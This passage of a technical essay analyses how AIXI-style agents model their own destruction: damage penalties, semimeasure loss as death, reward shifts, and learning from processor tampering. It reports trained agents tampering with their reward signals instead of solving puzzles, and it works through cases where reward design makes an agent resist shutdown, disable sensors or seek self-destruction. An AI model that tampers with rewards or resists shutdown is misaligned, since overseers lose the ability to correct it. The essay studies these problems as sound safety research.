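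The circuit described earlier, which subtracts 5 for a tear and restores it after a repair, has a similar limit. An agent that would lose 10 by silencing the circuit has no reason to do so over a single tear, but the penalty is also only a small deterrent against tearing.

Metoyer also found that a small incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour from agents that learn by trial and error. In 200 sampled layouts of each puzzle, at least one way of solving it earned more than 0.75, so an agent that knew the layout would do best to solve the puzzle. Where the reset action was available, the best plans Metoyer compared were to use it once or twice and then go to the goal. But agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to solve the first puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs when they could reset their needs, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. In the second puzzle, the figures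 were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents with the reset action kept behaving almost at random.

In the first puzzle, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 the agent still succeeded in only 3 of 20. On a simplified grid, a perfect planner would have stopped tampering at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on how fast the needs grew. AIXI plans perfectly within its own model, so it wouldn't fail the way these agents did. Engineers who train a real robot would have to set the penalty for tampering by testing the learner, because a penalty that deters an ideal agent may be too low to deter the learner.

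## Giving the agent a concept of death

A damage penalty gives AIXI a reason to avoid anvils, but AIXI still expects to receive percepts after an anvil crushes its processor. A more direct remedy would change this prediction so that AIXI expects nothing good after the anvil lands. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia tries several remedies of this kind after Rob objects to the punishment button.

Xia first suggests that AIXI already has a sort of death, because it doesn't care about any reward beyond its horizon. Rob answers that the programmer chooses the horizon in advance, whereas a disaster can happen at any time. If an anvil crushes an agent at step 10 of 1,000, the agent was counting on 990 more steps of reward.

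### Removing the wrong predictions

Xia then proposes editing the agent's hypothesis class. The programmers would identify the percepts that reliably indicate imminent death, delete every program that predicts more than the minimum reward after those percepts, and scale up the weights of the remaining programs.

Rob replies that deleting the programs that give rewards after a particular tick of the clock would be easy but wouldn't help. To delete the right programs, the programmers would have to work out beforehand every sequence of webcam images that might precede the agent's death, and even a single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms.

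The programmers could use an image classifier instead of a list, but any false alarm would then be disastrous. If the classifier mistakes a foam anvil for a real one, every remaining program predicts that every later reward will be the minimum. If the foam then bounces off and the agent receives an ordinary reward, all of those programs are contradicted, and AIXI's formula no longer gives the agent any basis for choosing an action.

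Xia's next idea is to run AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body. AIXI would remember terrible experiences from before its body existed, and might conclude that it would return to them if something destroyed the body. It would then behave like an agent that fears annihilation.

Rob expects the false belief to spread. The simplest program that computes ordinary physics plus a hell may differ from the simplest program for ordinary physics in many unexpected ways, so AIXI might come to fear other things too. Xia answers that AIXI would test any such delusions and find them false. But the proposal relies on AIXI being too afraid of hell to test whether it is real. If AIXI does investigate, it may work out that some humans once put it in a hell chamber, and that this has no bearing on what an anvil would do.

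A reader of the dialogue proposed a less cruel fiction. The trainers would teach AIXI that whenever its connection to the sensors breaks, time skips forward until someone reconnects it. They would also give it a prior under which the universe is likely to end after a certain amount of time, however few percepts AIXI has received by then. AIXI would predict that nobody would reconnect it after its destruction, so its next experience would be the end of the universe. This is closer to the truth than a belief in hell, but it works only if AIXI can already represent an end to its experience.

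### A symbol for death

AIXI receives its percepts as strings of 0s and 1s. Xia suggests adding a third symbol, 2, and treating it as death. Rob points out that calling 2 death changes nothing by itself, since AIXI could still predict more 0s and 1s after a 2. Xia therefore deletes every program that prints anything other than 2 after its first 2. This rule is easy to write down, unlike the signs of death on a webcam.

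At that point, Xia says, the programmers might as well include programs that halt. A program that stops supplying percepts is a fairly good match for a body that stops producing experiences, and AIXI wouldn't have to believe anything false.

Rob's main objection is that a program that prints everything AIXI has seen so far and then switches to death needs an instruction for the switch. At least one shorter program prints the same history and then continues in the same way. AIXI gives the shorter program more weight at the start, and ordinary experience can't change the relative weights because both programs predict it equally well.

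Xia offers the counterexample that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of AIXI's leading predictions should be 2 followed by 0 forever. A short program produces this sequence, and its decreasing pattern leads to the zeros. Rob replies that a change from 2 to 0 is too mild to count as death. For AIXI, the end of a sequence would be more like seeing the word "pineapple" after a long series of numbers. Xia thinks the zeros are enough, since some deaths could look like a complicated series that settles into an endless null output.

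Rob answers that AIXI's history at the cliff edge will be a confused set of memories rather than a countdown. In those memories, every run of 0s has eventually been followed by a 1, and every punishment has stopped. He compares AIXI to a person who has been burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast. Even after all that, the person wouldn't conclude that the universe will end if they try the toaster again.

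I think both are right about different cases, one might say of a failing battery and a falling anvil.

As a robot's battery runs down, its images might darken and its rewards might shrink, and a short program could extrapolate this decline to zero. But a working robot under a hanging anvil has seen no such decline to extrapolate from.

Another reader, Cyan, disputed the claim about length, arguing that a program in which AIXI's experience survives the anvil has to treat the part of the universe that does AIXI's computing as an exception to physics, which takes extra bits. Someone replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must single out that part anyway, because AIXI's actions and percepts pass through it. Dai's program E supports the reply, because its extra code already makes this exception, and ending the exception when the processor breaks would take more code.

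### The probability that no percept arrives

Programs that stop producing output were already in AIXI's hypothesis class when Xia proposed adding them, at least in the version of AIXI that theorists now usually study. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) builds a formal account of death on this fact.

In their version, each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next percept, like a program that tosses coins to decide what to print. In an ordinary probability distribution, the probabilities of all the possible percepts add up to 1. In a semimeasure they may add up to less, because on some runs the program halts or loops forever without printing anything more. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For a hypothesis *ν*, a history *h* and an action *a*, it is

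$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where the sum covers every possible percept *e*. If a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and nothing to the rest, the loss is 0.2.

AIXI's designers can't leave such hypotheses out, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print again (a form of the halting problem). A computer therefore can't list all the programs that keep printing without including some that stop printing.

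Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent in this theory is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. For any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

They compare this with a more familiar way to model death, as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. They prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the reward in the death state is 0. Turning any semimeasure's missing probability into the probability of entering the death state adds new possible futures to the calculation, but every step in that state contributes a reward of 0, so the value of every plan stays the same.

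AIXI therefore treats death as a reward of 0 per step, although nobody wrote that value into its formula. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps, a total of 600. If an action carries an immediate semimeasure loss of 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing, the expected total falls to 480.

### When death is the better option

Whether an agent avoids an outcome worth 0 depends on the value of its other options. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that already knows its true environment, including the chance of death at each step. They assume at least one available action has a value other than 0.

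If rewards can't be negative, this agent never takes an action that would certainly kill it at once. Such an action is worth 0, and the other action must be worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

If an agent is certain to receive a reward at every step up to its horizon, adding the same number to all rewards doesn't change its preferences, because every plan gains the same amount. But if the agent can die, a plan that ends early collects the addition fewer times. Suppose the engineers subtract 1 from every reward. The robot that expected 600 from living now expects −400, while death is still worth 0, so it prefers to die even though its task hasn't changed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the robot's preferences, because it scales the value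 of every plan by the same factor and leaves the value of death at 0.

A damage penalty can cause the same reversal even if nobody shifts the whole reward scale. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step, and an injury then subtracts 0.8 per step until someone repairs it, leaving −0.2 per step. If the robot expects no repair, the next 1,000 steps are worth −200, so it would rather drop the anvil on its processor if it believes this would end its percepts.

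A short penalty is less dangerous. If the injury heals after 100 steps, the robot loses 80 and still expects 520. With these numbers, death is better only if the pain will last more than 750 of the 1,000 steps. But penalties that continued until a repair gave AIXI a solid reason to avoid injury, whereas penalties that the circuit later refunded did not. The robot might also escape the pain by disabling the sensor, which would restore its reward of 0.6 a step and so be better than dying. A tamper-proof sensor would remove that alternative.

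The pain penalty and the concept of death can therefore work against each other. An AIXI that expects to keep feeling pain after the anvil falls has no reason to use the anvil to escape pain. If its designers give it a concept of death and keep the penalty, they may give it that reason. Xia's simulated hell avoids this problem because the designers can make hell worse than any injury.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire for a machine that keeps improving itself, because the machine would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way. Other proposed tripwires require the designers to specify a condition that the machine must not violate, and a clever machine might find a way round it. This one needs no explicit condition. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way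 to die would be hard. A robot in lasting pain would be suicidal by accident, and its designers would not have prepared a safe way for it to die.

### Keeping every reward positive

The obvious precaution is to limit the penalty or raise all the rewards so that even an injured robot receives more than 0.

Limiting the penalty means keeping it below the task reward at every step. A robot that earns 0.6 a step can lose almost 0.6 for an injury, but one that earns 0.1 must lose less than 0.1. The penalty is therefore weakest when the robot has little to do and earns little reward, though its hardware costs just as much to replace.

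If they add 1 to every reward instead, the healthy robot receives 1.6 a step and the injured one 0.8. The difference is still 0.8, so the robot has as much reason as before to avoid an injury that it would survive. But it now has much more to lose by dying. Suppose a rescue would add 40 to its total reward if it survived, but carries a 5% risk of death at the outset:

| | Value of staying safe | Value of attempting the rescue | Choice |
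|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 600 | 0.95 × 640 = 608 | Attempts it |
| 1 added to every step | 1,600 | 0.95 × 1,640 = 1,558 | Stays safe |

The change also gives the robot more reason to resist being switched off. If it sees a 10% chance that its owners will shut it down for good, it would now give up as much as 160 in task reward to prevent this, compared with 60 before the change. Martin and colleagues say that the range of rewards sets the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself. Engineers who choose the range only to keep the numbers positive are therefore setting that drive unintentionally.

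The engineers could instead write the death state into the agent's model and choose its reward. If the reward for death were −0.5 a step, the robot in lasting pain would compare −200 for living with −500 for dying, and stay alive. If the engineers added a constant to the other rewards, they could add it to this one too, and the robot's preferences wouldn't change. They would have to decide openly how bad death should be compared with injury and failure, which seems better than letting that depend on where zero happens to fall on the reward scale.

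### Survival as evidence of safety

The results about seeking and avoiding death assume the agent knows the true risks, but AIXI has to learn them. Martin and colleagues prove that it learns them badly.

In an environment where death is impossible, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying correctly approaches zero. The problem arises in environments where the agent can die. Every hypothesis that includes a risk of death has a safe counterpart that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but scales up their probabilities so that they sum to one. Whenever the agent survives a risky step, the safe hypothesis has assigned a higher probability to what happened. The risky hypothesis therefore loses weight relative to the safe one, and can never regain it, because only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis.

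Suppose AIXI starts out giving equal weight to the hypothesis that each blow to the processor casing has a 10% chance of ending its percepts and the hypothesis that blows never end them. After the agent has survived 20 blows, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 11%, and after 50 blows, about 0.5%. But if the first hypothesis is true, the next blow still has a 10% chance of ending the agent's percepts.

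Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true risk. They use a standard result that AIXI's total expected squared prediction error is finite if the true environment is computable and always supplies a percept. They apply this result to the safe counterpart of the true environment. Because the total error is finite, the individual errors must shrink towards zero, so AIXI's predictions must approach those of the safe counterpart.

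They call this an observation selection effect, since AIXI only sees histories in which it has survived. An engineer watching a hundred such robots would see about ten fail at the first blow, but each of the rest would have a record with no fatal accidents.

But AIXI need not conclude that it can't die. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with a safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI always takes the safe action, the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative weights stay the same. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive on its present course but still believes that the jump could kill it. It would lose that belief only by taking risks and surviving them.

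A damage penalty could help without teaching the agent about death. If the penalty keeps AIXI from knocking its casing, AIXI collects no misleading evidence that knocks are harmless, so it keeps whatever expectation of danger it started with. Training it with many survivable blows would erode that expectation, unless the blows also provided evidence of some other kind. If AIXI started out expecting almost no risk of death, the penalty would only preserve that low estimate.

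### What connects death to the hardware

Semimeasure loss is defined for a history and an action, with no reference to a processor. The theory works the same way whether the percepts stop because of an anvil or for no physical reason. An agent that knew the true loss for every action would avoid anvils without knowing what a computer was. But AIXI has to estimate the loss from its weighted programs, and the theorems don't show that those programs assign the loss to the actions that lead to anvils.

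Rob's argument about program length applies here too. If a program needs 20 extra bits to stop producing output when the simulated processor breaks, it has about a millionth of the weight of E. With 600 of future reward at stake, the possibility of death then lowers the value of dropping the anvil by only about 0.0006, so the agent would drop it for any larger gain. An agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, as Martin and colleagues say, but only if the probabilities it assigns to death are roughly right to begin with.

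Death in this theory is also all or nothing. If an anvil damages the agent's memory without destroying the agent, percepts keep arriving, so there is no semimeasure loss. AIXI still assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, though the damaged machine may not be able to. By contrast, Ring and Orseau's agents can foresee changes to their code but not the destruction of the machine that runs it.

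Bensinger pointed out in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not just the end of AIXI. The difference would matter to an agent that cares about the world, though not to one that cares only about its own rewards. A reader gave the example of an agent that ought to crash its spaceship into an asteroid to save the Earth. If the only hypothesis in which the crash kills the agent is a program that halts, the Earth ends too in that hypothesis, and the sacrifice looks pointless. A program that stopped sending percepts but went on simulating the Earth would describe the situation better, but semimeasure loss doesn't distinguish it from a program that halts.

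### Is the missing probability really death?

Hutter helped develop the death interpretation but has since co-written a paper that questions it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says he doesn't think the interpretation has been "sufficiently justified".

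Their alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. A program that stops producing output may have failed as a predictor, in which case its stopping is no evidence that the agent's observations will stop too. The agent then knows only part of the probability distribution, and any way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures is consistent with what it knows. The set of all the resulting distributions is called a credal set.

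Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic agent, which values each plan by the worst distribution in its credal set. They calculate this value with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future is one in which every remaining reward is 0, so the agent values plans exactly as if the missing probability were the probability of death.

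The two interpretations differ when the lowest reward isn't 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, because each reward is also multiplied by the chance that the agent has survived to receive it.

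Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic value of action 2 is higher than this, since the lowest reward in this environment is 1. Working it out gives 4/3. A third possibility is Solomonoff's normalisation, which ignores the programs that have stopped predicting and scales up the rest, so that the agent expects to survive every time:

| What the missing probability means | Always choosing 1 | Always choosing 2 | Better policy |
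|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Nothing (normalised away) | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

The choice of interpretation also determines what happens to the robot in lasting pain, though Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss damage penalties. Suppose −0.2 a step is the lowest reward the robot can receive. Under the death interpretation, an action that ends its percepts also ends the penalty. Under the pessimistic one, the robot counts each missing step as −0.2, so the action gains it nothing. Adding a constant to all the rewards raises the worst case by the same amount, so it doesn't change the robot's choices under the pessimistic interpretation.

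The pessimistic robot may be too timid instead. If its sensors can impose penalties that lower its reward to −1 per step, it treats missing probability as 1,000 steps of the worst pain it can feel. A healthy robot that expects a total reward of 600 would then give up as much as 16 in task reward to avoid a 1% semimeasure loss, compared with 6 under the death interpretation.

A technical advantage of pessimism is that a computer can approximate the pessimistic value from below, with estimates that never fall, for a wide class of utility functions. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative, because running a program for longer may reveal another percept with a negative reward and lower the estimate.

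Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest that theorists might look for a well-justified form of normalisation instead. An AIXI that normalised its predictions would never seek death as relief from pain, but it would once again expect a percept at every step, including the one after the anvil lands.

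## Teaching the agent by tampering with its hardware

An agent can't observe its own destruction, but it can learn from minor damage that it survives. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes to teach the agent this way. Engineers might, for example, stick a magnet to fuse 32 and let the agent see its right arm slow down. Xia expects AIXI to learn a correct model of its hardware from such damage, after which the engineers could release it.

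Disturbing the processor with a magnet would supply evidence that ordinary experience lacks. Until something disturbs the processor, Dai's program E predicts the same percepts as the longer program in which the agent's actions stop taking effect once the processor breaks. Xia also proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of the agent's transistors as a 0 or a 1, but inspecting the processor doesn't distinguish the two programs either. Rob replies that AIXI could predict every reading and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories. But the programs make different predictions about what happens when a magnet disturbs the processor, so the result can favour one over the other.

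### What a magnet can teach

What AIXI can learn depends on which part the magnet affects. If the magnet slows the arm, AIXI can learn this without modification. Its memory contains its choice to raise the arm, and its camera shows the arm rising slowly. AIXI can model the slowing as a fact about the environment, like the effect of mud on a wheel.

Rob objected to the plan because the agent may forget the tampering. Suppose a magnet erases the agent's memory of the last hour, so the clock on the lab wall seems to jump from two to three. If this happens every time, AIXI can learn that the magnet makes the clock jump. But its formula treats the history it has as complete, so AIXI would conclude that the world had skipped an hour, not that it had forgotten one. Xia's remedy, punishing the agent as it gets close to the magnet, works only if the magnet doesn't erase the punishments too.

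A magnet could also disturb the circuits that choose the agent's actions. This is the most useful case to learn from, because an anvil would destroy those circuits, but AIXI as usually defined can't learn from it.

### Watching itself act

Hutter expects AIXI to learn about its body without tampering, by watching its own actions through its camera. In describing this view, Wyeth compares the agent to someone writing on paper, who can read the words and see the hand holding the pen.

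AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as given and have to predict the images that follow. A program that describes the arm's length, mass and joints can predict thousands of images of the arm, and it is much shorter than a program that stores those images one by one. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, so it learns about its arm for the same reason that it learns about other objects, such as tables.

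A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested extending this by putting several agents in front of mirrors, with a smiley face that lights up whenever one of them receives a reward. The agents would then meet and could each plug into the others' streams of observations and rewards. If an anvil fell on one of them, the rest would receive garbage from its streams. The reader thought an agent might reason that it is computed in the same way as the others and should therefore avoid anvils. But AIXI can't reason this way because it can't represent itself as one of the machines.

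An agent also learns little about a properly working processor by observing itself. The images of the arm depend on the agent's choices, which every program already receives as input, so a program gains nothing by also describing the circuits that made those choices. Wyeth therefore makes an exception for the part that produces and stores the action bits. The agent can learn what that part does only if someone disturbs it.

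### Actions the agent didn't choose

Electrodes in a human brain can change the person's behaviour, and we infer from such cases that thinking is physical. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn this from the same kind of experiment. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before realising that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

The definitions differ only in how AIXI behaves off-policy. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action after any history. A history is on-policy if the policy would have chosen every action in it, and off-policy otherwise. (Machine-learning researchers more often apply the terms to training data. On-policy algorithms use only data that the current policy generated, as Hanna explains in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy and Simulated Data*.) AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines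 what it does on-policy but not what it does after an action it would never have taken.

The natural way to fill the gap is to have AIXI choose the best action given whatever actions have actually occurred. Wyeth compares this version to someone who watches a dumb friend play a video game badly, then takes over the controller and plays as well as possible from there. The watcher learns what the friend's bad moves do, but could have learned just as much about the rules by making those moves deliberately.

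Suppose a robot running this version can reach for a left tray or a right tray. It is about to choose left when a magnet disturbs its processor, so the arm goes right and the memory records "right". Wyeth calls this action corruption, meaning that interference with the hardware makes the action that takes effect differ from the one the policy selects. AIXI's history now shows the action "right" and the arm going right, which is normal. The policy didn't select that action, but AIXI's programs only predict percepts from actions, not the actions themselves, so an odd action can't count for or against any of them.

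Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the first trial refutes the hypothesis that the magnet flips the agent's actions, even though it is true. The hypothesis predicts that the arm will go left after a recorded "right", but the arm goes right. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as believing that its policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". The agent here keeps that belief even after the experiment overwrites one of its choices.

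### Recalculating past choices

Wyeth's remedy is for the agent to ignore its record of past actions and work out what it would have done. Its policy has to be deterministic, so it must break ties between equally good actions in a consistent way. The agent can then reconstruct its choices from its percepts alone:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here *e* stands for a percept and *a*\* for a reconstructed choice. The agent first calculates what AIXI would do at the very beginning. It combines this with the first percept to calculate the second choice, and continues until it reaches the present. The off-policy variant then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history:

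$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}) = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

The recorded actions appear only on the left. If nothing has interfered with the agent, the two histories are identical and the variant behaves exactly like ordinary AIXI. At step *t*, the variant has to recompute all its earlier choices, so it takes about *t* times as long to run.

The robot with the two trays now reconstructs its choice as "left" and sees on camera that its arm went right. This kind of mismatch occurs only when the magnet is on the processor, so the agent can explain it with the hypothesis "the magnet flips my action."

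The variant doesn't need to remember its actions, because the camera images show them. Wyeth thinks people may work in a similar way. We perceive our own actions, as when we hear our words or feel our hands move, and he suspects that we reconstruct the decisions behind them afterwards. He calls this argument far from rigorous. It also led him to a more radical idea, in which the agent drops the internal choices and predicts its own visible behaviour. He compares this idea with Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

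The variant still depends on remembering its percepts, so it only partly answers Rob's objection. When a magnet changes a choice, it leaves evidence that the agent can use later. But the agent reconstructs its choices from stored images, and if a magnet alters those images, the agent has no other record to check them against.

### Thirty trials with a magnet

Suppose the engineers run the two-tray experiment repeatedly with the magnet in place. The first trial rules out the simplest hypothesis, that the arm always obeys. The two serious candidates left are that the magnet flips the agent's action and that the arm moves at random while the magnet is there. If the flipping hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the random one.

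The flipping hypothesis predicts every trial correctly. The random one gives each result a probability of 1/2, so its weight halves on every trial relative to its rival. After *n* trials, the odds in favour of flipping are

$$2^{-20} \times 2^{n} = 2^{\,n-20}$$

After 10 trials the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against flipping. After 20 they are even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The penalty in bits for a long description applies only once, while evidence accumulates with each trial, so a true hypothesis with a long description can become as probable as its rivals as long as it predicts something they don't.

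Ordinary experience never gave the longer program this opportunity, and blows to the casing that have no visible effect don't either. The magnet works because it has an effect the agent can see.

The number of trials depends on the assumed 20-bit difference. If the hypothesis were 2,000 bits longer than its rival, the engineers would need about 2,000 trials to make the odds even. Wyeth assumes that any theory we can easily describe starts with a reasonable weight in AIXI's prior, though a badly chosen universal machine could prevent this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that, for simple sequence prediction, changing the machine changes the guarantees only by a constant, but that nobody knows of a comparable theorem for AIXI.

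### The theorem on action corruption

Wyeth also proved a result about how well the variant copes with interference. Let *μ* be the true environment, and let *f* describe the interference by giving the probability that an action *a*′ takes effect when the policy selects *a*. This probability can depend on what has happened so far, which the formula below writes as *h*. Wyeth then defines a second environment, *μ*_f, that has the interference built in:

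$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i, h_{<i})$$

The left side is the probability of receiving the percepts *e* after selecting the actions *a*. The right side adds up all the ways this can happen, one for each sequence of actions that might have taken effect instead. In the video game example, *μ* is the original game, and *μ*_f is the game as it appears to a player whose friend in another room sometimes hacks in and changes the moves. The player can treat these changes as part of the game.

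The theorem compares the variant, with someone interfering with its hardware in *μ*, to ordinary AIXI with sound hardware in *μ*_f. Any sequence of percepts is equally likely in both cases, so the expected reward *V* is the same too:

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

Suppose the left tray gives a reward of 1 and the right tray gives 0, and a faulty magnet sends the arm to the wrong tray one time in four. The variant selects left and receives an average reward of 0.75. In *μ*_f, nobody touches the processor, but the command "left" sends the arm to the wrong tray one time in four, so AIXI also averages 0.75 by giving that command.

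The proof starts with any sequence of percepts. The variant selects actions based only on its percepts, so the sequence determines all of its selections. The probability that a given list of actions takes effect and produces those percepts is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the interference turns the selected action into the effective one and the chance that the world responds with the right percept. Adding these probabilities over every possible list of effective actions gives exactly the sum that defines *μ*_f. AIXI would select the same actions in *μ*_f after the same percepts, so the percept sequence has the same probability in both cases.

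The second step fails for ordinary AIXI. It reads the corrupted actions in its memory, so its next selection can depend on how the magnet changed the last one. The percepts then no longer determine a single list of selections, and the sum doesn't reduce to *μ*_f.

Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that the variant deals optimally with action corruption if a computer could simulate the interference, in the sense that it does as well as AIXI would in a game whose rules included that interference. The agent still has to learn the rules, which a bad prior may prevent. The theorem also assumes that the policy keeps selecting actions at every step, which is true when a magnet disturbs a processor but not after an anvil has crushed it.

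### From the magnet to the anvil

The argument from magnets to anvils therefore depends on what the agent would infer. Wyeth imagines that, before giving the agent powerful actuators, the engineers show it plenty of data about the outside world so that it learns physics, and interfere with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. The effects of this interference follow the laws of physics, so the agent should come to favour environments in which those laws also determine what happens to its actions.

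This works better if the engineers use more than a magnet. Suppose they also heat the processor, lower its voltage, shine a laser on it and disconnect some of its memory. A separate rule for each of the five disturbances might take 20 bits, or 100 in all. A program that already simulates the laboratory could instead locate the processor in the simulation and compute what each disturbance does to its output. Wyeth expects the extra code for this to be short. If it takes 60 bits, it has about a trillion times the weight of the five separate rules.

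The general account also covers anvils. A crushed processor sends no signals to the arm, and nothing in the simulation repairs it, so the agent predicts that its actions will never take effect again. Before the tampering, a program needed extra bits to encode this permanent loss of control, but now it needs them to encode continued control. Rob suggests in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI might expect to lift heavier objects telepathically once its clumsy body was out of the way. An agent that had lost some control every time someone disturbed its processor could believe this only by adding a special exception to its model of physics.

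Suppose the robot earns 0.5 a step by working and nothing when its arm is limp, with 1,000 steps left. If it is 90% sure that a crushed processor would end its control for good, dropping the anvil lowers its expected reward by 450. If it had given that possibility a probability of one in a million, the expected loss would have been 0.0005.

A magnet that randomises or blocks the agent's actions prepares it better for an anvil than one that flips them, because the agent can't compensate. If a magnet flips its actions, the agent can learn to select right whenever it wants the left tray, and it loses nothing. The engineers should also vary how long they leave the interference in place. If they always remove it after a minute, the agent could learn that control returns after a minute instead of learning that control returns when someone removes the cause, and only the second rule gives the right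 answer for an anvil.

### Could the agent conclude that it has no control?

Physics determines the processor's output whether or not anyone interferes with it. The agent might therefore overgeneralize from the experiments and conclude that its choices never have any effect and that it is only observing a robot.

Wyeth thinks the evidence would prevent this. The processor's undisturbed output is very hard to predict from physics, especially since no program in the hypothesis class contains the whole of AIXI. But the agent can calculate its own choice exactly, and the arm always follows that choice when nothing interferes. Suppose a purely physical program predicts each undisturbed movement with a probability of 0.9. After 100 movements, the odds favouring the hypothesis that the arm follows the agent's choices over the physical program have risen by a factor of about 38,000. During tampering,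 the physical program predicts better. The favoured program should therefore use the agent's choices while the processor is sound and the processor's physics when something disturbs it. Freeman proposed this kind of mixed program to Dai.

The opposite belief would do little harm anyway because, as Dai argued to Freeman, programs unaffected by the agent's choices have no influence on its decisions.

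### A self-model or a useful mistake?

Wyeth grants that the variant can't literally believe that its choices depend on its brain. It believes it makes its choices somewhere outside the world, and that they have to pass through the processor.

Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* had debated a similar case. One imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI suspects that its effects on the world come from BRAIN. It tests this by making a trivial change to BRAIN when little is at stake, since dropping an anvil on BRAIN would do great harm if the suspicion were right. Bensinger found this reasonable, but replied that BRAIN "will always be just a tool" to AIXI. AIXI wouldn't expect any change to BRAIN to destroy its own inputs, outputs or thinking, and people are more careful with an object they believe to be themselves. The reader answered that AIXI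 would still expect to lose its influence over its percepts if BRAIN broke, and thought this was reason enough for care.

The reader is right about most ordinary work. The variant can even represent damage that makes the agent stupid, because the interference *f* can replace good moves with foolish ones in any computable way. An agent that understood itself would expect to become foolish, while the variant expects its arm to do foolish things that it can't prevent, but both have the same reason to avoid the damage. One of the AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on the problem doubted that any agent, human or artificial, can fully understand its own workings. He thought we can instead learn how our observations depend on earlier observations and actions, which is what AIXI learns.

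But the variant underestimates the loss from crushing its processor when it can collect rewards without doing anything. Suppose the robot's owners give it a reward of 0.4 a step even when its arm is limp, and 0.5 when it works. The variant expects to lose only 100 over 1,000 steps by crushing its processor, but it would really lose all 500. It would accept the anvil for any gain above 100, because the tampering taught it about losing control but not about losing its percepts.

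The variant's mistake about death sometimes makes it safer. A robot in lasting pain might destroy itself to escape if it understood death as a reward of 0. The variant would expect to go on feeling the pain after the anvil fell, with no way to get repaired, so it would not have this motive unless it also expected the anvil to break the pain sensor.

Another difference Wyeth mentions is that the variant can discover its dependence on hardware only through the effects of interference, and perhaps can't suspect that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist. He can't think of a case where this would be a defect in practice, but a move to a new computer may be one. An agent that knew it was a program would immediately expect its new processor to matter, whereas the variant would have to rely on the new machine's resemblance to the old one until someone interfered with the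 new one. Wyeth adds that the variant seems unable to reason about what its own existence implies about the world, though he isn't sure that this matters either.

According to the wiki entry that Fox created, a careful redefinition of AIXI's off-policy behaviour may patch the anvil problem "in practice". That cautious claim seems fair. The variant has a good reason to protect its processor, which a damage penalty alone doesn't provide, but its explanation of why the processor matters would be false.

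### Protecting the agent while it learns

The agent has no such reason at the start. After 10 of the 30 trials, the agent in the example still considers the true hypothesis about 1,000 times less likely than its rival. The engineers have to keep it away from anvils during this period, and Wyeth accepts that the variant needs some "paternalistic" guidance.

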